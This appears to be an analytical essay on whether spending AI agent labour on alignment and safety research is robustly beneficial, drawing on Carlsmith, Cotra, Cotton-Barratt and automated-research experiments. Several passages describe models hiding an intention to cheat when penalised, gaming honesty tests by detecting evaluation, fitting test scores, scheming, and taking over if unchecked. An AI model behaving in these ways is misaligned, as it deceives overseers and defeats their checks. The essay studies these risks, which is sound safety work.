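# Is directing AI labour to alignment and safety research robustly beneficial?

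## The claim and the conditions it must meet

Automated safety research is research on AI safety in which AI systems do much of the work. Several AI companies, funders and researchers want to devote very large amounts of AI labour to it. Some of them also hold that this would be a good use of the labour on almost any view of what the safety problem is and which line of research will solve it. If they are right, a funder need not settle the field's disputes before spending, but if they are wrong, spending without settling them could achieve nothing or do harm.

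Suppose that a foundation, or a company that runs its own AI systems, has a million agent-hours to assign. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, writing and running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent. The hours could go to safety research, new products, medical research or protecting hospitals from computer intrusion. The foundation or company could also save them for now, if next year's agents will do more with each hour. A million agent-hours would be a lot for a foundation, but much less for a
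large AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had around 30,000 agents at work at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026). That many agents would complete a million agent-hours in about 33 hours.

AI labour is research work that AI agents do. One can measure it in agent-hours, in the cost of the computing, or in the human hours it replaces. These measures can differ, because an agent may run all night on a problem that a good engineer would have solved in a morning.

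Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. An aligned system in this sense need not be capable or ethical. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, published in the AI publication Transformer, points out that an aligned system could faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Safety research is broader and includes alignment research, evaluation (testing what a system can and will do), monitoring (watching it while it works), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and other work to reduce harm from AI.

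An agenda is a research programme with its own view of what the safety problem is and how to solve it, and these views can differ fundamentally. Some researchers expect to learn most of what they need from experiments on current systems, so they run many of them. Others think that experiments on weak systems reveal little about much stronger ones, and that the field first needs a deeper theory of minds and goals. The first group would therefore see a million agent-hours of experiments as very valuable, while the second would see them as a distraction.

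### How the proposal developed

In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a term borrowed from the software business, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem at once. This product would be an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. Part of the appeal was economic, since the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into research.

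In 2023 OpenAI made this a company goal. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments with little human guidance. Leike explained on the podcast episode AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would work out how to make one such researcher trustworthy, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years. The team collapsed well before that deadline. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he remains hopeful. He does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, but he calls it a "much easier" task to build a system that does alignment research as well as its makers do and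 that they trust more than they trust themselves.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest argument for the proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He defines Leike's term "alignment MVP" more precisely, as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. People may still be supervising an alignment MVP, and safety may still depend on their supervision.

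By 2026 the idea had become part of the leading companies' plans. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they expect to use AI systems more in their safety plans as the systems improve. She added that people will remain the bottleneck unless they stop checking everything the AIs produce, which would give the AIs the power to take over. Some go further and hope that AI systems that design their own successors will find a breakthrough in alignment along the way. Fortune (2026) reported both this hope and many safety experts' fear of the same process in an article on OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

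### How much AI research AI systems now do

Agents already do a good deal of AI research, though rarely alone. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates the company's research and engineering on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large pieces under close direction, but it did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. These are Anthropic's ratings of its own work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits that companies share no standard method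 for such ratings and that having AI systems grade work that AI systems produced is risky.

OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks that agents finish without help. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that over the same period the agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day.

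An elevenfold rise in agent-hours is a rise in activity, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that OpenAI's counts do not by themselves establish faster science. It adds that agents remain weak at research judgement and at planning experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. An estimate of the pace of the research itself is available only in a second-hand account by Globaia. It comes from METR, an independent evaluator that worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and neither 1.3 times nor 3 times would have surprised it. These numbers cover AI research as a whole, most of which is not safety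 research, but they show that the labour exists in quantity and that somebody has to decide where it goes.

### Carlsmith's argument for the alignment MVP

Carlsmith begins with two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, capable AI systems help people build still more capable ones. In the safety loop, people with safe access to capable systems use them to get better at handling the next generation. He worries that the capabilities loop could take off while the safety loop does not. Safety would then fall behind, because capabilities research would run at machine speed and grow with the supply of chips, while safety research would depend on human researchers, who are slow and few. Transformer estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and roughly 600 by 2025.

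Carlsmith names four exceptions to this conclusion. The safety problem might be easy enough to solve with a small amount of human work. Powerful AI might be a long way off. Governments and companies might hold back capabilities research for years, which he calls capability restraint. Scientists might learn to run human minds on computers, which would provide human researchers who work at machine speed. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of these, but the argument matters less to anyone who thinks one of them is likely.

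So far this shows only that machine-speed safety research would be useful. The next part is meant to show that aiming for it costs little in feasibility. It compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, that is, to an AI far more capable than any person which still does what people intend. On the humans-only route, people do all the alignment research themselves. On the alignment MVP route, they first build an AI that does alignment research safely at expert level, and then work with it. The steps are these:

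1. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, since it could do alignment research safely and at least as well as the best people.
2. So building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who can build the superintelligence can build the MVP.
3. If people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can also build one with the help of alignment MVPs, which by definition work safely and are at least as good as they are.
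4. So wherever the humans-only route is open, the alignment MVP route is open too.

The reverse does not hold, because people might be able to build an alignment MVP but unable to reach an aligned superintelligence without it. So the route through the MVP is at least as likely to be feasible as the humans-only route.

That much is close to a matter of logic, and few critics would dispute it. Carlsmith also claims that an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, so building one first saves time. This does not follow from the four steps and, as he says himself, is the claim to dispute. Nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence may already lie in getting an AI to do expert alignment research safely, in which case building the MVP would be nearly as hard. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring problems of their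 own. He also concedes that building a helper first does not always make sense, and gives the example of folding one's laundry. A helper is worth building when the task is hard to do alone, the helper would help a lot, and building it is much easier than doing the task.

A larger gap in the argument concerns the word "safely". The four steps compare routes that are open, but leave out what may happen to people who try them. Someone who tries the MVP route may end up relying on a system that only looks like an alignment MVP, a risk that is absent from the humans-only route. Carlsmith is aware of this problem. He suspects that many critics object less to AI help itself than to help from AI that people have not aligned well enough. But the gap limits how far the argument can help the foundation decide how to use its million hours. Today's agents are not alignment MVPs, so an argument about what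 an MVP would contribute, once built and known to be safe, does not settle whether present agents' hours should go to safety research.

Carlsmith also considers the case where both routes fail because even expert-level alignment research would not be enough. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers. He says that automated research that falls well short of an MVP could still produce evidence that the problem is this hard, and so help persuade people to stop. This is the closest he comes to saying that the labour is useful whichever view is right. The benefit depends on someone acting on the evidence.

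### What "robustly beneficial" means

Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research and should try extremely hard. That falls short of calling it robustly beneficial. An option is robustly beneficial if it is better than a stated alternative under every plausible combination of the disputed assumptions. To put it in symbols, let *s* be a scenario, meaning one complete set of answers to the disputed questions, and let V(*a*, *s*) be the value of option *a* in that scenario. Then *a* is robustly beneficial relative to *b* just in case

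V(*a*, *s*) > V(*b*, *s*) for every plausible *s*.

Decision theorists would say that *a* dominates *b* over those scenarios. An option that is good on average has to meet a lower standard. One weights each scenario by its probability *p*(*s*), adds up, and asks whether

Σ *p*(*s*) V(*a*, *s*) > Σ *p*(*s*) V(*b*, *s*).

Any option that passes the first test also passes the second, whatever the probabilities are. An option can pass only the second, as the following table illustrates with invented numbers.

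| Use of the million hours | Results sound, capabilities barely affected (60%) | Results sound, capabilities sped up (20%) | Results convincing but wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research of every kind | 10 | 4 | −5 | 5.8 |
| Only the safety research that people can check | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Protecting hospitals from intrusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Safety research of every kind has the best average, but it does much worse than protecting hospitals if the results turn out convincing but wrong, so it is not robustly beneficial relative to protecting hospitals. Safety research that people can check has a lower average, but it does better than protecting hospitals in all three scenarios. If the probability of convincing but wrong results rises above about 41%, and the other two scenarios keep their present proportion, the average for safety research of every kind falls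 below that for protecting hospitals. A funder who puts this probability at 20% and one who puts it at 50% will therefore disagree about whether safety research of every kind is better than protecting hospitals, but both will prefer checkable safety research to protecting hospitals.

The table also shows that robustness depends on the alternative. Checkable research is robustly beneficial compared with protecting hospitals, but not compared with safety research of every kind, because it does worse in the first column. The claim that AI labour on safety is robustly beneficial therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative.

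People often use "cost-effective" or "necessary" in place of "robustly beneficial", but the terms mean different things. "Cost-effective" is about value per unit of cost. Safety research might be better than leaving the agents idle in every scenario and still produce too little value for its cost. "Necessary" means that no acceptable outcome is possible without the thing. A necessary step can be far from robust, as when an operation is a patient's only hope of recovery but can also kill patients who would have lived another year without it. Carlsmith's argument about the two feedback loops, where it works, shows that automation is close to necessary in a world of fast progress.

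The test also depends on which scenarios count as "plausible". No option passes if every imaginable scenario counts, but nearly any option would pass if its supporters could choose the scenarios. Nor can a funder rely on experts to say which scenarios to drop. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, that a whole community spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and could not work out who was right. When informed and honest people still disagree that much, a test of robustness has to count both of their views as plausible.

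### Reassigning, buying and building

Talk of directing AI labour to safety runs together three different actions.

A company can reassign labour it already has without changing the total, so the effect depends on where the agents come from. If the company takes them from capabilities research, it slows that work a little while helping safety. If it takes them from defending its own computers, it helps safety research but weakens its security.

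A foundation is more likely to buy AI labour. This takes no agents away from capabilities research, and the money goes to an AI company, which can spend it on its next model.

Either of them can also build AI that is better at safety research, by collecting examples of good alignment work for training, writing tools and interfaces, and training systems on the research tasks themselves. Carlsmith expects this to be laborious. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and AI systems tend to be good at the tasks people have worked to make them good at. This kind of work affects capabilities most directly, because it changes what AI systems can do.

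Carlsmith relies on the difference when he answers the worry that such projects speed up AI. He says they need not make useful AI labour available any sooner, because they can concentrate on using it heavily once it exists. (He thinks making it available sooner is often worthwhile too, especially where the overlap with general capabilities is small.) Evidence about one of the three actions does not carry over to the others. If an experiment shows agents doing well on a safety task, that is a reason to reassign agents or buy more of their time, but it does not settle whether anyone should train the next model to be better at the task.

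### Five premises

The claim of robust benefit rests on five premises. Each must hold in every plausible scenario or, where it fails, the labour must still be better spent on safety than on the alternative.

1. *Absorption: safety work of most kinds can absorb the labour.* If agents can help with only a few kinds of work, or if the work soon waits on human review or scarce chips, extra hours add little. One agenda may gain a great deal while another gains nothing.
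2. *Checking: people can tell good results from bad.* A wrong result that someone catches costs the hours that went into it, but one that a company believes may lead it to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith draws the contrast with capabilities research, where a failed training run usually means that the team tries again. A hidden flaw in the argument that a system is safe may leave nobody in a position to try again.
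3. *Spillover: the safety gains outweigh the capability spillover.* Capability spillover is the part of a safety project's effect that makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. Carlsmith expects it to be small next to the enormous sums that already go directly into capabilities.
4. *Control: more controllable AI is good whoever controls it.* Successful alignment research gives developers and users more of what they intend, and some of them intend harm.
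5. *Allocation: the labour really goes to safety and does not displace something better.* Carlsmith lists several ways in which this could go wrong. The promise that AI will do the safety work may give companies cover for dangerous projects, make people complacent or draw effort away from slowing AI down, and people may spend effort now that would have achieved more with better systems later. He grants most of these as real concerns and still thinks that the approach deserves a substantial share of the field's effort.

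The consequences depend on which premise fails. If Absorption fails, the labour is worth roughly nothing, and any alternative that achieves something is better. If Checking or Spillover fails, the value can be negative. If Control fails, whether the labour helps or harms depends on who ends up holding the system. If Allocation fails, the safety research may never take place, whatever the company has announced. A strong result on one premise can make up for a weak result on another if the claim is only that the labour is good on average, but not if the claim is that it is robustly beneficial.

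The premises are also in some tension. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can test by experiment, because they can tell whether the agents' work is good. But much of that research resembles ordinary machine-learning work. Capabilities researchers also badly want methods for getting an AI to do a task as intended and for judging output that a person could not easily judge alone. Carlsmith finds this encouraging, since it gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem of checking. But it counts against the Spillover premise, because the safety research that agents can do best and people can check best may also be the research that does most to make AI more capable.

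## Which kinds of safety research AI labour can do

The "regardless of agenda" claim depends most directly on the Absorption premise. A foundation that does not know which agenda is right can ignore that uncertainty only if AI agents can do useful work on nearly all agendas. Agents do some research tasks well and others poorly, depending largely on whether anyone can tell when a task has been done well.

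### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike suggested placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines the two ends. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether a result is good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people can do even though they could not write down exactly how they do it.

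AI systems tend to be better at tasks with clear results, because companies can train them on those results. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI systems are so good at coding because whether a program ran is a training signal that is hard to fake. A person can also read and approve a proposal within minutes, so an AI can learn to write proposals that people like. Training an AI to carry out a one-year plan is much harder, because the result comes so late. Cotra says her friends who do safety research by running machine-learning experiments already get large speed-ups from AI, while she gets much less help with grant decisions and open-ended thinking.

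Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy work than capabilities research does. A capabilities team can usually measure the property it wants, change the training and measure again. An alignment team wants to know whether a powerful system would do harm if it had the chance, and it cannot safely test this directly. It has to rely on measurable proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or results from weaker models, and drawing conclusions about alignment from them takes fuzzy judgement.

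Even tasks that look crisp, because an attempt either works or fails, contain such judgements. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks another AI system to find its failures. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation, such as whether a result would hold outside the experiment. In later stages, agents would invent the metrics and research programmes themselves, and people would assess the work much as a funding body does. Present practice is closer to the early stage.

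### How people judge research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they mainly ask whether some quantity improved. Capabilities research has many such quantities, including how well a model predicts internet text. An example from alignment research is training a model to flatter its users less, measured by how often it flatters them.

Normal science, as in biology or physics, involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what to try next. These fields have still made steady progress, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments that limit what anyone can go on believing and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. One of his alignment examples is the discovery that language models trained on insecure code become notably misaligned. No single number measures how important that discovery is, but other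 researchers can replicate it and test explanations for it.

Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof is available when they need to judge it. Carlsmith's standard cases are philosophy and futurism, and his alignment examples include attempts to formally define agency, or what it is for a system to act on goals. The category depends on how people can check the work, so Carlsmith excludes relativity, which took enormous insight but which physicists could test. Questions can also leave the category. For example, researchers long discussed in the abstract whether an AI might deceive the people training it, and they can now run experiments on parts of that question.

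Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments are convenient to run as well as comparatively easy to check. Researchers can study a model's behaviour and internals far more freely than a neuroscientist can study a brain. The experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing than capabilities experiments. But he says that if the first and most expensive stage of training turned out to produce scheming models, which secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times with variations, and chips rather than labour would then limit the work.

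He worries most about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. But he is not certain that such research will be harder to automate, because it does not have to wait for experiments and he already finds AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### What is worth automating sooner

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field differently. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments, given some notion of what alignment is. Conceptual alignment research means improving that notion and working out how to achieve and measure alignment. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data, monitoring it during training, or training it on an AI's judgements of its behaviour. He compares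 empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

He sees little reason to speed up the automation of empirical research. It needs nearly the same abilities as the automation of capabilities research, which companies seem on track to achieve, so agents that can do it are likely to arrive anyway. This argument is about what to build, and it leaves open how many of the agents' hours should go to alignment experiments once they exist. Carlsmith thinks a great many should.

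Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt still thinks that speeding up its automation would probably be good, if it can be done, because it would help with both alignment and macrostrategy. He suggests better training examples, better tools, and benchmarks for conceptual research that AI developers could aim at. He admits that this is "somewhat fraught", since AI that is good at conceptual research could contribute to dangerous technologies. In his view, though, anyone who automated conceptual alignment research well would have little left to do, because the resulting AI could prepare the automation of everything else and assess how far to trust it.

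Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics as conceptual work, because he can easily imagine agents automating the rest of empirical research without it. Agents could then raise any score they were given, but people would still have to choose the score. In practice, the people who run alignment experiments usually design the measurements too, and this is often the hardest part of their work. He concludes that better metrics are more urgent because many automated experiments are coming.

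### Six agendas compared

Most agendas mix these kinds of work. In interpretability, for example, one task is training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, classes this as specified technical work when someone has already chosen the layer and the settings. In March 2026 he expected agents to do nearly all such work within six to twelve months. A second task, working out what one of the features represents, is more open-ended. A third is deciding whether a model's "persona" is best understood as a cluster of internal states, a hidden variable or something else, which requires a judgement that he does not expect AI to supply before late 2027.

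The table applies the same questions to six agendas. Scalable oversight, in the fourth row, covers methods, often using AI help, that let people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

| Agenda | What an agent could do unaided | Feedback it would get | Where a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Train tools on a chosen part of a model; change a feature and record what happens | Whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted | What a feature means, and whether the explanation covers anything that matters for safety |
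| Behavioural evaluation | Run test suites, write new scenarios, sort transcripts | How often a behaviour appears | Which behaviours to look for, and whether the test would reveal them in a system that hides them |
| Alignment training | Propose a training method, apply it to a small model, revise it | Scores on safety and capability benchmarks | Which benchmarks to use, and whether they measure the intended property |
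| Scalable oversight | Build a debate from a specification and run it on questions with known answers | How often the judge reaches the right answer | Whether success carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows |
| Mathematical theory | Prove a stated result, look for counterexamples | A proof checker accepts or rejects each step | Whether the definitions capture the real concern |
| Conceptual work on goals and agency | Suggest definitions, objections and distinctions | Counterarguments from people or other AI systems | Nearly everything, including what counts as progress |

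Scalable oversight has proved harder than its row in the table suggests. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate has progressed slowly, even though the team is strong and has access to automation. Some obstacles were hard to foresee, such as AI judges on a jury having opinions that were too closely correlated. The signal for training the debaters is also sparse and flawed.

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics. In March, Africa guessed that agents would automate well-defined theoretical work six to twelve months later than machine-learning experiments. By Thanksgiving, Zvi had reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that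 lets a computer check every step, so people can trust it without reading every line. If the report is right, theoretical research agendas could soon use a lot of AI labour.

Alignment theory has few problems whose statement is agreed on, whereas mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis states since the nineteenth century. One of Africa's examples of an unsolved problem is defining what it means for one model to "align" its successor, precisely enough that someone could write the procedure as a program. If the definition is wrong, even a flawless proof about it would do nothing for safety.

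Africa thinks that formalisation, or turning a vague worry into an exact question, limits most of the agendas his team considers. Three of the five explicitly state that the right crisp questions are still missing. An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an evaluation team spends 80% of its time building and running tests, that a conceptual team spends 20% on tasks that agents could take over, and that both spend the rest on judgement. If agents did their part instantly, the evaluation team could finish five times as many projects and the conceptual team 1.25 times as many. In general, if people must still spend a share *j* of their present time on each project, the team can finish at most 1/*j* times as many, however many agents it has.

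Africa expects AI to roughly double the speed of formalisation by serving as a brainstorming partner. If AI halved the time both teams spend on judgement, their limits would rise to ten times and 2.5 times. The gap would remain, and agent-hours beyond those limits would add nothing for either team. So even evaluation research, which suits agents well, can use only as much AI labour as the people working on it can direct.

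### The pull towards measurable work

A company with idle AI agents will tend to give them tasks that show results within a day, because managers can report a rising score to their superiors much more easily than a definition of agency that seems slightly clearer. If the labour goes where progress is visible, a large supply of it will favour agendas based on learning from experiments on current systems, even if nobody has decided that those agendas are right.

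A reader's comment under Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. People can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue or chip production, but they can evaluate alignment only by their own fallible judgement. The same reasoning applies within safety research, because agents can get objective feedback from a benchmark but not from a philosophical problem.

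The pull towards measurable problems predates AI agents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved over a year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress empirically. That may well have been wise. But if human researchers, who can do both kinds of work, shift towards measurable problems, we should expect a stronger shift when the workers are AIs that are much better at measurable problems than at other kinds.

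Besides getting less labour, the neglected agendas might be set back by work on the others. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies three concepts of alignment and claims that realistic interventions can promote alignment on one concept while being "actively counterproductive" on another. It attributes the conflict partly to different views of where the danger lies. An experiment that Carlsmith mentions suggests how this could happen. Researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its task, and the model went on cheating but hid the intention. Someone who cared only about reducing signs of cheating in the written reasoning would have counted that as progress, but it was a setback for any agenda that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch it cheating.

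### An honesty score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. One failure was deception, which they define as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not optimised for.

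A team of five agents working for 48 hours uses 240 agent-hours, and the researchers mention scoring about 150 methods to get a typical best result. The foundation's million agent-hours would therefore cover more than 4,000 such projects and about 600,000 training methods, not counting the cost of the chips for training.

Suppose a company had AI agents spend those hours raising a model's score on a single honesty test. To count an answer as a lie, the test must establish what the model believes. One way would be to ask the model a question in a neutral setting, treat the answer as its belief, and then ask again under pressure. The model could score better by becoming more honest, but also by learning to repeat its earlier answer whatever it believed, by becoming vague, or by recognising when it was being tested. The agents would receive the same reward in each case.

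Finding out which of these had happened would require a better account of what it means for a model to believe something, and a test based on that account. Agents earn no score for supplying such an account, and the few people who might supply it could be busy reviewing the agents' methods. After a year, the company might have a nearly perfect honesty score and be no closer to knowing whether it measures honesty.

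Chen and colleagues took precautions against a narrower form of this problem. For each failure they used three to five benchmarks from different sources, kept another benchmark hidden from the agents, and then tested the best methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that optimised only one benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, so the variety of the tests, which people had chosen, mattered a great deal. These precautions can expose a method that exploits the quirks of one test, but they would not expose a mistake that all the tests share, such as treating the model's own statements as evidence of its beliefs.

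Cotton-Barratt describes a worse possibility, in which people are better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring whether it has done so. If they then used agents to optimise the best available metrics, the resulting system would be less aligned than if they had followed their own best guess about how to train it.

### Choosing agendas by experiment

A supporter of automation can accept most of this and reply that experiments that are easy to run help people choose between research agendas. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately misalign in some way to study the problem, as biologists study fruit flies. Researchers can measure how easily the misalignment arises and how well remedies work. AI agents could run thousands of these experiments, and if a remedy fails even in this setting,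 the agenda behind it looks less promising.

Carlsmith goes further and proposes using empirical research to improve how people judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training and see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with AI help. They could also test forecasts of events that the AI had not seen in training. In each case someone already knows the answer, so an experiment can show whether a method of judging works. AI agents could run a great many of these experiments and invent new ones.

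Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, and that it could then do much of the conceptual research. He doesn't think this is circular, since people could also build an AI that does physics research without first doing much physics themselves. If he is right, labour spent on experiments now will help conceptual research later.

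This reply works only to the extent that lessons from current systems carry over to much stronger ones. Experience with current systems has already changed some minds. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In the same article, Yudkowsky still fears that there will not be enough time to learn from mistakes. Cheap experiments can help researchers choose between agendas whose predictions about current systems differ, but they can do little to settle the dispute with people who think such systems are the wrong thing to study.

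### Funding what automates well

Cotra suggests that funders should sometimes favour research because AI can automate it. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI turned out to be really good at mathematics, a funder might deliberately move its technical grants towards mathematical research, because much more of it would get done. She would also have grantees repeatedly test how much of their work AI can do and consider moving towards the parts that are easy to automate.

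Directing AI labour to the research where it is most productive can have the highest expected value, even if that research is less likely to be on the right track. Suppose that a funder gives a mathematical agenda a 20% chance of being on the right track and a conceptual agenda 40%, and that an agent-hour achieves ten times as much in mathematics. The expected value of an hour is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the mathematics and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the conceptual work, a factor of five in favour of mathematics. But choosing mathematics is not robust, because the hours spent on it achieve nothing if only the conceptual agenda is on the right track.

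In contrast to her advice on grants, Cotra says that people should in many cases specialise now in whatever AI will find hardest later. Africa would likewise stop funding people mainly to carry out specified experiments, and instead fund researchers who are good at choosing directions and turning worries into exact questions. These suggestions are compatible with Cotra's advice on grants if the funder treats agent-hours and people's hours as different resources, using agents where they achieve most and people for the work agents would otherwise leave undone. In the honesty score example, that would mean paying researchers to work out what a model's beliefs are and giving them the authority to reject a benchmark that agents had already spent months improving.

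### What remains of "regardless of agenda"

Nearly every agenda includes some work that AI agents can do. Even a researcher who works only on definitions of agency can have them search for counterexamples, check proofs or list objections. So the claim is true in the weak sense that some AI labour could help whichever agenda is right. But most of a million hours of that labour might still be wasted, because a small group of conceptual researchers could direct only a small part of it.

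The stronger reading, that funders need not choose between agendas before they spend, does not hold at present. They choose when they assign the hours, and without thought they will mostly choose experiments on current systems and existing measures. People who believe in those agendas should welcome this. Someone who thinks the field first needs a deeper theory of minds and goals would get a little help with proofs and criticism, and might reasonably prefer that the foundation spend the hours on protecting hospitals. The Absorption premise therefore holds for much of the safety research that people can test by experiment, and for mathematical theory where researchers have settled what to prove. It holds for conceptual research only in small quantities, until agents become much better at judgement or people find better ways to check such research.

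## What automated safety researchers have achieved in experiments

In 2026, Anthropic researchers twice gave AI agents safety research problems whose solutions could be scored numerically, and the agents outscored people both times. A group led from Princeton University gave agents research questions that had no such score, and the agents wrote two papers that experts rejected outright.

### Learning from a weak teacher

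People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study this problem by using a small, weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model may learn the weak model's mistakes, so researchers look for a training method that gets it to perform as well as it would with correct labels.

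In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was to train a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours.

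Success here means a high "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (fully taught student's score − teacher's score)

The fully taught student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the fully taught student answers 80%. A method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the fully taught student.

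Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. In the example, these PGRs would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison favoured the agents, though. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. The agents could also submit predictions on the test questions without limit and see the score each time, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting those questions.

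Still, some of the agents' methods are ones that a good statistician might have been pleased with. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of the two answers is better. Use several phrasings and both orders, and record how firmly it leans each way.
2. Use these leanings to estimate how often the teacher goes wrong on examples of each kind.
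3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to correct the labels again, and repeat.

Several directions succeeded even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail. They also say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. That is encouraging for the Checking premise, but they expect methods to become harder to follow if agents are rewarded only for the score.

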